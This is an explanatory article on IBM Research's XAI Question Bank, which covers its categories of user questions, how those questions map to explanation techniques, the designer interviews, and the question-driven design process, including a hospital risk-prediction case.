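# The XAI Question Bank: designing AI explanations around users' questions at IBM Research

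## What is the XAI Question Bank, and how does it match questions to explanations?

The XAI Question Bank is a list of about 50 questions that people ask about artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as "How often does the system make mistakes?" and "Why is this instance predicted P instead of Q?" In 2020, Q. Vera Liao, Daniel Gruen and Sarah Miller of IBM Research published it in the paper *Questioning the AI*. They first used it as a prompt for interviews with designers, then proposed it as a tool for deciding what an AI product should explain to its users. They sorted the questions into nine main categories and matched six of these to technical methods that produce explanations.

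The number of questions depends on the version. Shen and Huang (2021) counted 43 in *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, and Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) counted 49 in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*. Researchers still use the categories. *SimXAI* (2026), a study of chat systems that explain a model's predictions, spread its test questions across several of them.

### Explainable AI and the complaint about it

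Explainable AI, or XAI, covers methods and design work meant to make an AI system's workings and outputs understandable to people. Some researchers use the term only for techniques that make a model's decisions understandable. Liao and colleagues use it broadly, counting facts about a system's data and accuracy as explanation too.

Engineers now build most AI models by giving a learning algorithm many past cases with known outcomes. The algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions fit those cases. People can read some of the resulting models directly, such as a small decision tree, which is a flow chart of simple tests. But a deep neural network has so many numerical weights that nobody can tell by looking at them why it labelled a photograph a wolf. Researchers call such models opaque, or black boxes, and write separate algorithms to explain them. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021),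 in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, and many others call the explanations these algorithms produce post-hoc. They can be global, describing how the whole model works, or local, describing how it arrived at one prediction.

By 2020 researchers had published hundreds of papers on explainable AI, but Liao and colleagues thought many of them had the wrong starting point. They repeated the computer scientist Tim Miller's complaint that designers of explanations rely on "researchers' intuition" of what a good explanation looks like. Their example is a model that predicts flu. One of the most popular kinds of explanation, feature importance, ranks the model's inputs by how much each contributed to the prediction. It would show a doctor that sneezing and headache counted towards flu, which she presumably knew already. She may want to know why the model predicted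 flu rather than a cold, which has similar symptoms, and the ranking doesn't help her with that.

The mismatch arises partly from whom the algorithms were made for. According to the 2021 paper, researchers developed many of them to help engineers inspect their own models during development, and engineers differ from a product's users in what they know and why they ask. Published advice on choosing among the methods was similarly aimed at data scientists. It sorted methods by steps in the development process, such as whether the explanation comes before or after training. A designer who has found out what a nurse wants to know cannot use such a guide to look up a method that fits the nurse's question.

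Human-centered XAI tries to start from what particular people need to understand and work from there to the algorithm. Sipos and colleagues describe it as the study of explanation needs among users without AI expertise. In *The Who in Explainable AI* (2021), Ehsan, Passi, Liao and colleagues compared how people with and without a background in AI perceive explanations. They reasoned that it matters who opens the black box, as well as whether anyone can.

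### Explanations as answers

The XAI Question Bank records people's needs as questions so that designers can work from them. The idea came from Tim Miller, who reviewed social-science research on how people explain things to one another and treats an explanation as an answer to a question, typically a why-question. Liao's slides for a later talk, also titled *Questioning the AI*, add the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger's point that how effective an explanation is depends on the question. If so, nobody can rate a method of explanation as good or bad in general. For example, the flu ranking is a fair answer to "Which symptoms counted?" but a poor answer to "Why not a cold?".

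Other researchers had sorted users' questions before, including for software help systems. The closest forerunner was Brian Lim and Anind Dey's work on context-aware software, which acts on what it senses about a user's situation. They showed people online scenarios involving such software and sorted the questions they asked into "intelligibility types": input, output, why, how, why not, what if, what else, certainty and control. The types became the basis of a toolkit for generating explanations, and a decade later Lim et al. (2019) were still using them to choose explanation features for AI systems.

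### How the authors built the bank

Liao and colleagues wanted a list of questions that existing techniques could answer, so they started with those techniques instead of starting with people's questions as Lim and Dey had.

They first separated methods from algorithms. An explanation method is a form of explanation, such as a ranking of features, and several algorithms may be able to produce it. In an example from Liao's slides, a user asks why a model classified a husky as a wolf. The method is to show how much each part of the picture contributed to that label, and two well-known algorithms, LIME and SHAP, can each compute the contributions.

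Surveys of the field commonly classify explanation methods by whether the explanation is global or local, how complex the model is, whether the method works on any model or only one type, and at what stage of development engineers apply it. Liao and colleagues judged the last three to be data scientists' concerns. They wanted a taxonomy based on the forms of explanation users see, and found the closest one in a survey by Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues. It has three families of methods, which explain the whole model, explain a single outcome, or inspect how the output changes when the input changes. After consulting other surveys, Liao and colleagues added a fourth family, explanation by example, and arrived at nine methods.

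They then matched the methods to Lim and Dey's questions. *How*, *Why*, *Why not* and *What if* carried over directly. Some methods answered questions missing from Lim and Dey's list, so the researchers added two new types. *How to be that* asks what change, usually the smallest, would give a case a different prediction. *How to still be this* asks what change, usually the largest, would leave the prediction the same. Four more XAI experts reviewed the resulting table.

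The last three categories, *Input*, *Output* and *Performance*, also draw partly on Lim and Dey. Descriptive facts about a model are enough to answer their questions, without an explanation algorithm. For every category, the authors wrote a leading question and two or three further examples. They meant the list as a prompt for interviews and did not claim it was complete. The interviews added more questions and a group labelled *Others*.

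Because the researchers built the list from existing explanation methods, a question outside the three factual categories had little chance of getting in if no algorithm of the time could answer it, however often users asked it. This limit is in some tension with the human-centered aim, but the researchers accepted it deliberately. They wanted to see where available techniques fall short of what users need, so they first had to set out what those techniques could do.

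### The nine categories

The sample questions below follow the full list in *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people affected by algorithmic decisions want to know. In the bank, "instance" means a single case, such as one patient or one loan applicant, and P and Q stand for two possible predictions.

| Category | What the user wants to know | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Input (later Data) | What the model learned from | What kind of data does the system learn from? |
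| Output | What the system produces, and what to do with it | What does the system output mean? |
| Performance | How well the system works, and where it fails | How often does the system make mistakes? |
| How | The logic of the model as a whole | What features does the system consider? |
| Why | The reasons for one prediction | Why is this instance given this prediction? |
| Why not | Why the model did not make some other prediction | Why is this instance predicted P instead of Q? |
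| What if | The prediction for an altered case | What would the system predict if this instance changes to…? |
| How to be that | The change that would bring a different prediction | How should this instance change to get a different prediction? |
| How to still be this | The changes that would leave the prediction as it is | What is the scope of change permitted to still get the same prediction? |

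Some of these questions are easy to confuse. *How* is global and *Why* is local, although in ordinary speech "How did it decide that?" could mean either. Users ask *What if* to learn the result of a particular change, and *How to be that* to learn what change would produce a particular result. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), which also organizes methods by question, has an entry nearly the same as *How to still be this*: "What changes can I make without changing my prediction?"

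### Which methods suit which questions

The 2020 table pairs the nine methods with the six categories that call for an explanation method. It separates each method's primary questions from partial matches, which the method can answer only in some cases. The version here keeps that distinction for three methods and lists all matches together for the other six.

| Family | Method | What the user sees | Questions |
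|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | Global feature importance | The weight of each feature in the model | How (primary) |
| Whole model | Decision tree approximation | A readable tree that imitates the model | How (primary); Why, Why not, What if (partial) |
| Whole model | Rule extraction | If-then rules that imitate the model | How, Why, Why not, What if |
| One prediction | Local feature importance | How much each feature of this case contributed | Why (primary) |
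| One prediction | Local rules or trees | A rule that this case fits and that guarantees the prediction | Why, How to still be this |
| Counterfactual inspection | Feature influence | How the prediction moves as a feature changes | What if, How to be that, How to still be this |
| Counterfactual inspection | Contrastive or counterfactual features | Features that would alter the prediction if changed, absent or present | Why, Why not, How to be that |
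| Examples | Prototypical examples | Similar cases with the same outcome | Why, How to still be this |
| Examples | Counterfactual examples | A case that differs slightly and has another outcome | Why, Why not, How to be that |

A decision tree is an example of a partial match. An engineer can build a small tree that approximates an opaque model, and a user can then follow a single case down its branches to find a reason for the decision. But the tree may not cover every case, and where it disagrees with the model, it gives a reason for a decision the model never made. Rules extracted from the model can have the same problem.

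Seven of the nine methods provide some kind of answer to *Why*, and no other category has more than four methods. The popular method of ranking features for a single prediction matches only *Why*, so a product that offers just this ranking addresses one of the nine categories.

The bank has no separate category for Lim and Dey's "what else" type. Mohseni et al. (2018), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, define a what-else explanation as showing the user similar inputs that lead to the same or similar outputs. In the bank, showing such prototypical examples is a method that can answer *Why* or *How to still be this* questions. Mohseni et al. also report that these examples can mislead when the training data are unevenly distributed, so a method matched to a question in the table may still not answer it well.

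### An invented example: one loan, six answers

Suppose a lender scores applicants by taking their income in thousands of dollars and subtracting 10 points for each missed payment. The lender approves anyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant with an income of $45,000 and one missed payment scores 45 − 10 = 35, so the lender refuses her.

If she asks *How* the system works, the answer is the rule and the cutoff, which are the same for every applicant. If she asks *Why* she got her result, the answer is that her income added 45 points and the missed payment took away 10. A ranking of features by size would put income first, even though income counted in her favour. If she asks *Why not* an approval, the answer is that she is 5 points short, and her present income would have been enough without the 10-point deduction for the missed payment. She could not have worked that out from the *Why*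 answer, because it doesn't include the cutoff.

*What if* she earned $48,000? She would score 38 and still be refused. She learns that a $3,000 raise is too little, but she has to keep guessing to find out how much would be enough. The answer to *How to be that* is that she needs either an income of $50,000, which would bring her score to exactly 40, or a record with no missed payment, which would bring it to 45. She can work towards only the first, since she cannot undo a missed payment. This answer overlaps with the answer to *Why not*, and the 2020 table lists contrastive features and counterfactual examples for both questions.

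The answer to *How to still be this* is that any income below $50,000, with one missed payment, leads to a refusal. That is of little use to a refused applicant, except as a warning. An approved applicant might well ask the same question. If she had an income of $60,000 and no missed payments, she would learn that her income could fall to $40,000 before the decision changed.

With a rule this short, anyone who has the answer to *How* can work out the other five answers by hand. An opaque model provides no such rule, so each question needs a method suited to it.

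The applicant could know the complete rule and still have questions in the three factual categories. An *Input* question would be which past loans the lender used to choose 10 points per missed payment, and how many of those borrowers resembled her. An *Output* question would be whether a score of 35 means a final refusal or a referral to a loan officer. Under *Performance*, she might ask how often approved borrowers fail to repay, or how many of the people the lender refused would have repaid. The lender can't answer that last question from its own records, because it never lent those people money.

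## What did 20 IBM design practitioners say users want explained?

Liao and colleagues took their draft list of questions to 20 people who worked on the design of AI products at IBM and asked what their users wanted to understand. The designers often put explanations of particular predictions first, especially surprising ones, but they lacked good ways to provide them. The techniques they knew in 2020 could show what had led to a prediction, but not why the model hadn't made the prediction the user expected.

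### How the interviews worked

The researchers chose design practitioners because their job connects what users need with what engineers can build. They recruited through IBM's internal chat groups and required participants to have experience designing an AI product and a good understanding of its users. Most were designers or user researchers, but the group included a data scientist and a project manager. Five worked on business decision support and five on medical tools. Others worked on human resources software, a customer-service chatbot or tools for training AI models, and three led design teams across several products.

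Of the 16 products Liao and colleagues counted, 11 gave users some description of the data or the algorithm, but only 6 explained individual decisions. Many of the designers were therefore describing a need their own product did not yet meet.

Each interview took 45 to 60 minutes by video call, with a shared online whiteboard. The designer first described one product and said when and why its users needed to understand the AI, then listed as many questions as possible that users would ask. The researchers then showed cards with questions they had drafted and asked, for each card, whether users had raised such questions and, if not, when they might. If there was time, the designer also sorted the cards by priority.

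To save time, the researchers put the nine categories on six cards. *Why* and *Why not* shared one card, and *What if*, *How to be that* and *How to still be this* shared another. The sorting therefore cannot show whether designers thought *Why* was more urgent than *Why not*.

### What the interviews added to the bank

The recordings lasted about 1,000 minutes. The researchers picked out 607 passages about explainability and sorted them into themes. They also found 170 questions that users might ask and checked each one against the nine categories.

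| Result of the check | Questions | What the researchers did next |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted a category | 124 | Looked for kinds of question missing from that category |
| Fitted no category and did not apply to AI products in general | 22 | Set them aside |
| Fitted no category but applied more widely | 24 | Grouped them into five new forms of question |

The nine categories covered 73% of all the questions, or 84% excluding the 22 that the researchers set aside, such as a request for a summary of an article. Both figures may slightly overstate the bank's coverage, because some of the 170 questions came up outside the listing exercise and designers may have thought of them while looking at the cards. Also, one researcher sorted the questions, in discussion with the others, and a different person might have defined the categories differently.

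The 124 questions that fitted still helped to extend the bank. The researchers treated questions with the same intent as one question. "How was the data created" and "where did the data come from" were both about the source of the data, which the list already covered. A question about sample size had a different intent, so they added it. They also added questions about the kinds of mistakes a system makes and the scope of what it can do.

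The five new question forms went into the group labelled *Others*, which *Information That Matters* reprints. One is how the system will change over time, and another is how to improve it. A third, a follow-up, is why the system uses or ignores a certain feature, rule or set of data. The other two are what a technical term means and what results other people have had with the system. All nine explanation methods in the 2020 table describe a model as it stands, so users can't learn from them how the next update will change it.

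### *Why* without *Why not*

Questions about particular predictions came up for every product, and the card for them often ranked at the top. Users tended to ask these questions after something unexpected happened. This fits Tim Miller's claim in his review that someone who asks "why?" usually has another outcome in mind and wants to know why it didn't happen.

One designer of a tool that forecast clothing sales had tried LIME, a feature-importance algorithm. LIME could attribute a poor forecast for a pair of jeans to their boot cut, but she still wondered whether the forecast would have been different for another cut. Designers of text systems had a similar problem with highlighted keywords. The highlights showed users which words had influenced a wrong answer, but not why the system had made the mistake.

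Shen and Huang found the same gap in research on language systems. They classified the forms of explanation in 218 papers on explaining such systems, published between 2015 and 2020. Highlighting parts of the input accounted for about 44% of the total, while only three papers focused on counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change to get a different output. A designer of a text product therefore had few techniques to choose from, even if she knew the research well. Researchers had done more work on counterfactuals for images and tables of data, so the clothing designer's trouble may have had more to do with which techniques had reached product teams.

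Counterfactual methods could help with *Why not*, but users seldom asked counterfactual questions outright. Only three of the 170 questions belonged to *What if*, *How to be that* or *How to still be this*. Yet when designers saw the card, several thought of uses for the answers. A supply-chain manager could try different plans and compare their costs. A chatbot user could learn how to rephrase a request the bot had misunderstood, and someone training a model could find faulty training data by seeing which changes to an example altered the output.

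The researchers concluded that counterfactual explanations had potential as product features. Three questions are little evidence of existing demand, and designers may have been polite about an idea an interviewer had presented. But users may not think to ask for something no product has offered, and the interviews are not enough to tell which is true.

### The other categories

To the researchers' surprise, designers repeatedly ranked *Performance* at the bottom, especially for users without a background in AI and for less critical decisions. They hesitated to show accuracy figures because many users would find them hard to interpret. A system that did well on test data might also do worse on a customer's own data, and users would have to check its output whatever the figure was. Designers also had doubts about confidence scores. One called a score of 67% a "stupid and hard to use metric",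 since people don't normally attach numbers to how sure they are.

Despite the low ranking, designers thought users needed to know whether a system was good enough for a given purpose and what kind of mistakes to expect. For example, engineers can often tune a medical system to miss fewer tumours, but it will then raise more false alarms. Doctors will accept many false alarms to avoid a missed tumour. Knowing which way the system was tuned, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show, could change how they respond to its warnings.

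Questions about *Input* and *Output* mattered most when people were starting to use a system. For *Input*, users wanted to know the limits of the training data: how large the sample was, whether it left out important groups, and whether past patterns would still hold. For *Output*, they asked more about what to do with a score than about what it meant technically, and they wanted to know how the output affected other parts of the system.

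People who checked a system's quality, could adjust it, or had a background in AI or data analysis were most interested in *How* questions. Others wanted much less detail. One designer would have described a system simply as keyword matching. Another did not expect busy doctors to stop and read about an algorithm, but thought they would want some confirmation of how it made decisions. Many of the *How* questions were only about the top features, or whether the model used a particular one, so a full set of extracted rules would give more detail than they needed.

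### Why users want different explanations

The most important question depended partly on what the user wanted to do with the answer. A designer of a supply-chain tool said that managers who see a warning of a late delivery need to know the cause before they can act. They can't do anything about the weather, but a quick phone call may solve a smaller problem. Liao and colleagues connect *Why* and *How to be that* questions with deciding how to act, and *Performance* and *How* questions with judging how far to rely on the system.

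Other users wanted to work with the AI more effectively. Doctors who understood how a system extracted information from their notes could change the way they wrote those notes. People who trained or corrected a model wanted to find its faults. Some designers also felt an ethical duty to explain, whatever users meant to do with the explanation.

A user's aim can also affect the choice of explanation method. The designer of one natural-resources tool thought similar past examples suited its users, who already reasoned by analogy. A designer of a clinical tool objected to having an AI justify its recommendations at all, arguing that doctors already know how to choose a treatment and need help with everything around that choice. Her team had its system present evidence as a doctor would, by finding a paper that matched the patient and showing the paper's findings on the treatment.

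The researchers identified four further factors:

- **Point of use:** whether the user is new to the system, deciding how far to rely on it, or facing an odd result, a breakdown or a recent change.
- **Algorithm and data:** which kind of algorithm the system uses, and whether it works on tables, text, images or video.
- **Decision:** how much depends on it, how quickly the user must make it and how complex it is.
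- **User:** what the person knows about AI and about the subject, their attitude to AI, and their role.

The researchers offered these factors as things to examine when studying a particular product, and did not measure how strongly any of them affects people's questions. In 2021, Liao and colleagues called this variability a key challenge and argued that general guidelines might be too coarse to handle it. A guideline for "doctors", for instance, would cover both a doctor trying a system for the first time and one puzzled by a single prediction after months of use.

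### What stood in the designers' way

Designers who knew what users wanted explained could still have trouble providing it. One designer said doctors cared most about an uninterrupted workflow, and extra explanation got in the way. Product teams also had to protect proprietary data and worried about the legal and marketing consequences of revealing how an algorithm worked.

Some explanations also put users off the product by exposing reasoning they found wrong, oversimplified or out of date. The researchers regarded this aversion as unnecessary. It may sometimes have been, but users who trust a system less after seeing bad reasoning may be right to do so. The researchers themselves distinguished between raising trust and helping people trust a system as much as it deserves, and noted that product teams mostly worried about too little trust.

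Designers also depended on data scientists to build the explanations. Liao and colleagues report that data scientists and product teams were reluctant because implementing explanations would create technical debt, leaving them with more to maintain or repair later. In a 2021 paper, Liao and colleagues also mention the pressure to ship a first usable version quickly. Many designers didn't know the algorithms well enough to say which one would meet a user's need. One team lead described everybody as "feeling their way in the dark with no lights".

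The designers asked for guidance on working out what their users needed explained, and for help designing the explanations, including examples they could show to engineers.

### How far designers can speak for users

Everything the study found about users came through designers. As Sipos and colleagues point out, the interviews drew on practitioners' past experience and did not involve anyone using an AI system at the time. Designers and user researchers have better grounds for their views than an algorithm's inventor relying on intuition, but they may remember striking complaints better than routine confusion, and their own opinions can influence what they report. It is hard to tell, for example, how much of the hostility to confidence scores came from users. The low rank of *Performance* reflects designers' priorities, and users might have ranked the cards differently. *Information That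 Matters* later found different needs among people affected by algorithmic decisions.

Liao, Gruen and Miller acknowledged this limit and two others. All 20 people worked for one company, and design practice may differ elsewhere. The researchers also focused on products for analysis and decision support, where a mistake can have serious consequences and people have more reason to want an explanation. The results therefore provide little evidence about film recommendations or photo filters. The 170 questions are also not a random sample, so their proportions don't measure how often users ask each kind of question.

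The IBM study covered a single company, but for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies. Seventeen were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and only one was a user-experience researcher. Some of their complaints matched those at IBM. Many who had tried LIME and SHAP felt uneasy about them, and one said that LIME gave him very different results from run to run. A data scientist in healthcare found that a list of the top ten features didn't help doctors unless they could act on those features.

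Hong and colleagues also found stronger signs of demand for counterfactual answers. The head of AI at a bank said customer-facing staff looked for explanations that would help them turn a declined loan into an approved one. This is a *How to be that* question, and it was prompted by a business need rather than a question card. It makes the IBM designers' enthusiasm for such answers more credible than the three questions alone do.

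Unlike the designers, the data scientists used explanations to test models, compare versions and persuade colleagues that a model deserved trust, and for many of them the persuading often came first. They also struggled to work out what their colleagues didn't know and how to tell them, whereas IBM's designers had trouble winning over data scientists. Because the two studies agree, the shared complaints are less likely to be peculiar to IBM. The agreement is weaker evidence of what users want, because Hong and colleagues also relied mostly on people who build AI systems.

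## How does a product team get from users' questions to a working design?

In 2021, Liao and colleagues responded to the IBM designers' request for guidance with a four-step method called the question-driven design process. A team collects users' questions about the AI, decides which kinds matter most, finds techniques for answering them, and checks the resulting design against users' reasons for asking. In the one case the researchers described in detail, a hospital system, the team found during the last step that a technique it had chosen answered a common question correctly but gave doctors and nurses little they could act on.

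### The four steps

The researchers developed the process in workshops with 11 volunteers, including designers, data scientists and XAI researchers. They then presented it to 10 more practitioners and revised it. All 21 worked for the same large technology company.

In the first step, once designers and users have agreed what the AI is supposed to do, the designer asks users what questions it would have to answer to be "useful, effective and trustworthy". The designer also asks why users want to know and what a good answer would look like.

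In the second step, designers sort the questions into categories, using the bank as a guide, and choose which categories to design for. They can choose by counting the questions in each category, or the team can vote, weighing how valuable an answer would be to users against how hard it would be to build. Designers separately sort users' reasons for asking and turn them into user requirements, which state what users want an explanation to help them do. Two people may ask the same question for different reasons, so a team can't learn from the questions alone what its explanations have to achieve.

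Designers and engineers then work together to choose techniques for the leading categories of questions. In the fourth step, designers draft an interface and the team compares it with the user requirements, preferably with users' help. Both the interface and the algorithm may have to change, and new questions may come up. Liao and colleagues set no standard for when a design is good enough.

If a team can't interview many users, the researchers suggest that it use the bank as a checklist and ask a few users which questions apply, or even pick out the likely questions itself. But a team that picks the questions itself is again relying on its own intuition. Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021), drawing on 222 papers in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, noted a similar problem in research, where the "user questions" do not always come from actual users.

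A checklist can also mislead when users fill it in. In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) warn that people tend to say yes when asked whether they want an explanation, because they don't think of the downsides. But they report an industrial study in which people came up with more needs, and more varied ones, when they saw a set of categories after first answering freely. That supports showing people the question bank late in an interview, as the IBM researchers did with their cards in 2020.

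### The mapping guide

For the third step, Liao and colleagues reversed their 2020 table. A designer using the old table had to go through nine methods to see which ones matched a question. In the 2021 mapping guide she starts from the question and reads across to explanations that could answer it, and then to techniques that produce them. Four of its nine rows, shortened, look like this:

| Question category | What to show the user | Suggested techniques |
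|---|---|---|
| Why | The features of this case that determined the prediction, a rule the case fits, or similar cases with the same outcome | LIME, SHAP, Anchors, ProtoDash |
| Why not | The changes this case would need to get the other prediction, or typical cases that had that outcome | Contrastive Explanation Method, ProtoDash |
| How to be that | Features that could alter the prediction if they changed, or very similar cases with a different outcome | Contrastive Explanation Method, DiCE |
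| Performance | Accuracy figures, the uncertainty of each prediction, or the model's strengths and limitations | Standard metrics, Uncertainty Quantification 360, Model Cards |

The middle column is for designers, who can use it without knowing the algorithms. The right-hand column is for engineers and, in the original, links to code they can run. The guide also covers the three factual categories that the 2020 table left out. For these, it mostly points to standard documents such as Model Cards, which record what a model is for and how well it performs.

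One data scientist who commented on the process complained that what "everyone talks about is LIME and SHAP". The guide shows teams other techniques, but it focuses mainly on those already available in software toolkits, so it probably omits promising methods that nobody had packaged. The researchers also warn that it leaves out technical difficulties, including doubts about whether post-hoc explanations are reliable enough for some uses. They intended the guide for standard systems that give people predictions or recommendations, and advise teams to treat it only as a suggestion.

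### The hospital case: nine clinicians and 54 questions

In 2020, a team at the company was working with a large hospital on a system to predict patients' risk of adverse events, such as unplanned hospitalization. Doctors and nurses would use the predictions to decide which patients needed more attention. The engineers chose a recurrent neural network for its performance, although this type of model is opaque, and trained it mainly on claims data from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mostly for older people.

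The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, five from the hospital and four who already worked with the company as "sponsored users". In the first half of each interview, the participants talked about how they judged patients' risk and tried to prevent hospitalizations. The interviewers then asked them to imagine an AI system helping with this and to say what they would want to ask it.

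The nine participants asked 54 questions, between 3 and 12 each, and the team collected 37 comments on why they were asking and what answers they expected. The participant who asked 12 had a lot of experience with AI. Some of her questions were about the patient, such as "What are the main risk factors for this person?", and others were about the model and its training data. She also asked what had worked for other patients with the same risk profile. The researchers classed this as a *How to be that* question because she wanted to know how to lower the risk. Clinicians seldom used the bank's wording, so the team had to interpret many questions before sorting them.

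The team ranked the categories by number of questions, which gives more weight to people who ask more, and one participant had supplied more than a fifth of the total. Counting how many people asked each type of question is safer. All nine participants asked *Why*, six asked *How to be that*, five asked about the data and four asked about performance. These four categories became the priorities. The questions about data surprised the researchers, since nobody had mentioned data when describing what the system should do. The clinicians seem to have worried that the patients in the training data might differ from their own.

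From the comments, the team drew five user requirements. The explanations should:

- help the user discover information about a patient that is not obvious;
- help the user determine the most actionable next steps in managing the patient;
- help the user decide whether to spend more time on the patient;
- allow the user to assess how reliable a particular prediction is;
- increase the user's confidence in using the system.

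The team chose a technique for each question category and planned to judge the whole design against all five requirements. It could not pair each category with a single requirement because people asked *Why* for any of the first four reasons.

| Category | What the team chose |
|---|---|
| Why | A ranking of the patient's risk factors, from a feature-importance analysis |
| How to be that | The Contrastive Explanation Method, to find changes that would lower the predicted risk |
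| Data | A pop-up panel with the data's source, size, patient demographics and gaps |
| Performance | A confidence level with each prediction, in words and as an error bar |

For *Why* questions, the guide suggested LIME and SHAP, but the team used a different feature-importance analysis because they could reuse code from an earlier project. They could reasonably choose for convenience, since any of these methods would have given clinicians the same form of explanation.

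The match for *Performance* was weaker. The clinicians had asked about the system's limits, such as which patient populations it might work worse on. The engineers doubted that a general description of those limits would hold across cases or be of much use, so they showed the model's uncertainty about each patient instead. Doctors can use that to spot predictions they should be wary of, but it doesn't show which groups the model tends to get wrong, and a model can be confident but wrong about patients unlike those in its training data.

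### Advice nobody could follow

The Contrastive Explanation Method looks for the features that would most alter a prediction if they changed. In the hospital design, it also showed how much each change would lower the patient's predicted risk. The team hoped these figures would help clinicians decide where to spend their time, since a small drop in risk might not justify the effort.

When the team compared the first version with the user requirements, they found that it did not give users actionable next steps. The risk factors to "eliminate" included a visit to the emergency department and mood disorders. The algorithm did not consider whether anyone could change a feature, or how hard that would be, so it could propose changing a patient's demographics or medical history. Even when a feature could be changed, the screen did not show how. One participant had warned in the interviews that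 suggestions had to be plausible and affordable: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July".

An example with invented numbers shows what went wrong. Suppose the model puts a patient's risk at 70%. Without last year's emergency visit, the prediction would be 50%, and if she did not smoke, it would be 64%. The algorithm ranks the visit first because removing it lowers the prediction more. This correctly answers *How to be that*, but it doesn't help her nurse, who can't undo a past visit any more than the refused loan applicant could undo a missed payment.

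The team's engineers stopped the algorithm from suggesting features on a list of unchangeable ones. Data scientists and designers then listed the features that often appeared in its output and, with advice from healthcare experts, linked them to guidelines or resources wherever they could. A clinician would now find information about the pneumonia vaccine, and a link to order it, next to "pneumonia risk". "Smoking" led to advice on quitting and to support programmes.

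The invented patient's list would now start with smoking, something her nurse can help her change, though the possible reduction would shrink from 20 points to 6.

Even so, the figures describe the model's prediction, not the patient's health. The model learns which features tend to go with hospitalization, whether or not they cause it. If smokers in the data are also poorer and see doctors less often, some of those 6 points may reflect poverty, and quitting smoking would not remove that part of the risk. With the healthcare experts' advice, the suggested actions are better supported than they would be by the algorithm's output alone. But Liao and colleagues don't report testing whether acting on the list lowered anyone's risk.

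### How much the two cases prove

The hospital case is good evidence for recording users' reasons separately from their questions. The team had matched a popular question to a suitable technique, and it could have stopped there if it had recorded only the questions. It found the fault because it had also written down why clinicians wanted the answer.

Ordinary user testing might also have found the fault, since a nurse would probably have objected to a screen advising her to eliminate a past emergency visit. No second team designed the same system by another method, so the benefit of the process over normal design work is unknown.

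The researchers published only an early prototype and an example from the first round of internal revision. The designers went back to the same clinicians for feedback, but the researchers withheld the final system and the last user study as proprietary. Readers therefore can't tell whether the finished design helped the clinicians understand the predictions or make better decisions. The team also included several XAI researchers. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that other teams may find the third step harder and need training first, and the 2020 interviews suggest that many would.

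In the second case, a system for crime analytics, the team had completed only the first half of the process when the paper was published, but it had already come across user questions that the question bank didn't cover. Users configured their own models as well as receiving predictions, so they asked what data a model could handle and how to set it up.

As a final check, Liao and colleagues found it helpful to have users try a prototype and rate how well it met each requirement. But for a requirement such as greater confidence, a high rating may mean little. *Supporting Users in Understanding Intelligent Everyday Systems* (Eiband, 2019) describes an experiment in which 30 people used a program that recommended meals. Ten saw real explanations, ten saw none, and ten saw "placebo" explanations that had the form of a reason but contained no new information. The placebos produced about as much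 trust as the real explanations. The groups were small, but the result is a reason to check what users have understood as well as how confident they feel.

### Other ways to find out what to explain

*Bringing Transparency Design into Practice* (Eiband, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes an older process that includes such a check. The team developed the process with the makers of a commercial fitness app. Experts first describe how the system works, and researchers then find out how users think it works. Users choose which differences they want to know about, and designers build prototypes to explain those. The researchers then ask users again how the system works and compare their answers with what the design was meant to teach. The process can uncover misunderstandings that users would never ask about because they don't know they have them. But a user may understand a system perfectly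 and still not know what to do next, which is the problem the hospital's requirements were meant to address.

Other researchers start by describing how people would use a system. In 2019 Christine Wolf proposed writing scenarios, short stories about people using a future system, to work out what they would need to understand. Liao and colleagues also recommend scenarios for systems so new that users can't think of questions. *Persona-Based Requirements Engineering for Explainable Multi-Agent Educational Systems* (2026) combines scenarios with invented typical users, such as a medical student practising on an AI patient. Each resulting need is a single sentence stating that a particular user wants to understand why, what or how the AI decided, in order to achieve some goal. Engineers can easily work from these sentences, but each one ties a question to a single goal, so the hospital team would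 have needed several for *Why* alone.

Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2027), in *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, collected users' needs for explanation without an interviewer or a prototype. They gave 13 employees of an electricity grid company written, step-by-step descriptions of two programs and asked them to note where they needed an explanation. The employees spent 40 to 50 minutes each and noted 153 needs in total, or about 12 per person. The researchers compared this with an earlier study, in which interviews produced about as many needs per person in 34 minutes but also took up an interviewer's time. Many of the 153 needs were about how to operate the software, so the total is weak evidence of how well the method would draw out questions about an AI model. Both programs were also already in use at the company, and the researchers have not yet tried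 the method on a product still in development.

Once a team knows what users need, it has to write those needs as requirements that engineers can build and test. Obaidi and colleagues drew up ten rules for doing this and built them into a tool that uses a language model to draft and check the requirements. Six practitioners took an average of 1 minute 25 seconds to write a requirement with the tool, against 1 minute 51 seconds by hand, and 18 developers rated the results about equally good. The tool did not make vague ideas specific. One of its weakest drafts called for explanations to make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand", without identifying the parts that confused people. The hospital team's fifth requirement, to increase users' confidence, has a similar weakness because it doesn't specify how to test whether a design meets it.

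### Labels, popovers and cards

IBM's current public guidance deals mainly with where an explanation should appear. *Carbon for AI*, an extension of the company's design system, requires an "AI label" on every interface component that contains AI-generated content. Clicking the label opens a popover, a small window with a short explanation of that result, and users can then open more detail. Under the guidance, designers should show explanations only when users need or request them, which suits the doctors in the 2020 interviews who did not want their work interrupted.

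The public *Carbon for AI* page doesn't mention the bank, and IBM reserves its fuller guidance on explainability for its own staff, so there is no public evidence that the guidance grew out of the bank. The two would still work well enough together, since a designer who follows *Carbon for AI* knows where the popover goes but has to decide what to put in it, and users' questions are one way to decide. IBM also lists building trust and increasing usage among the benefits of good explanations, but the placebo experiment suggests that a popover could build trust without informing anyone.

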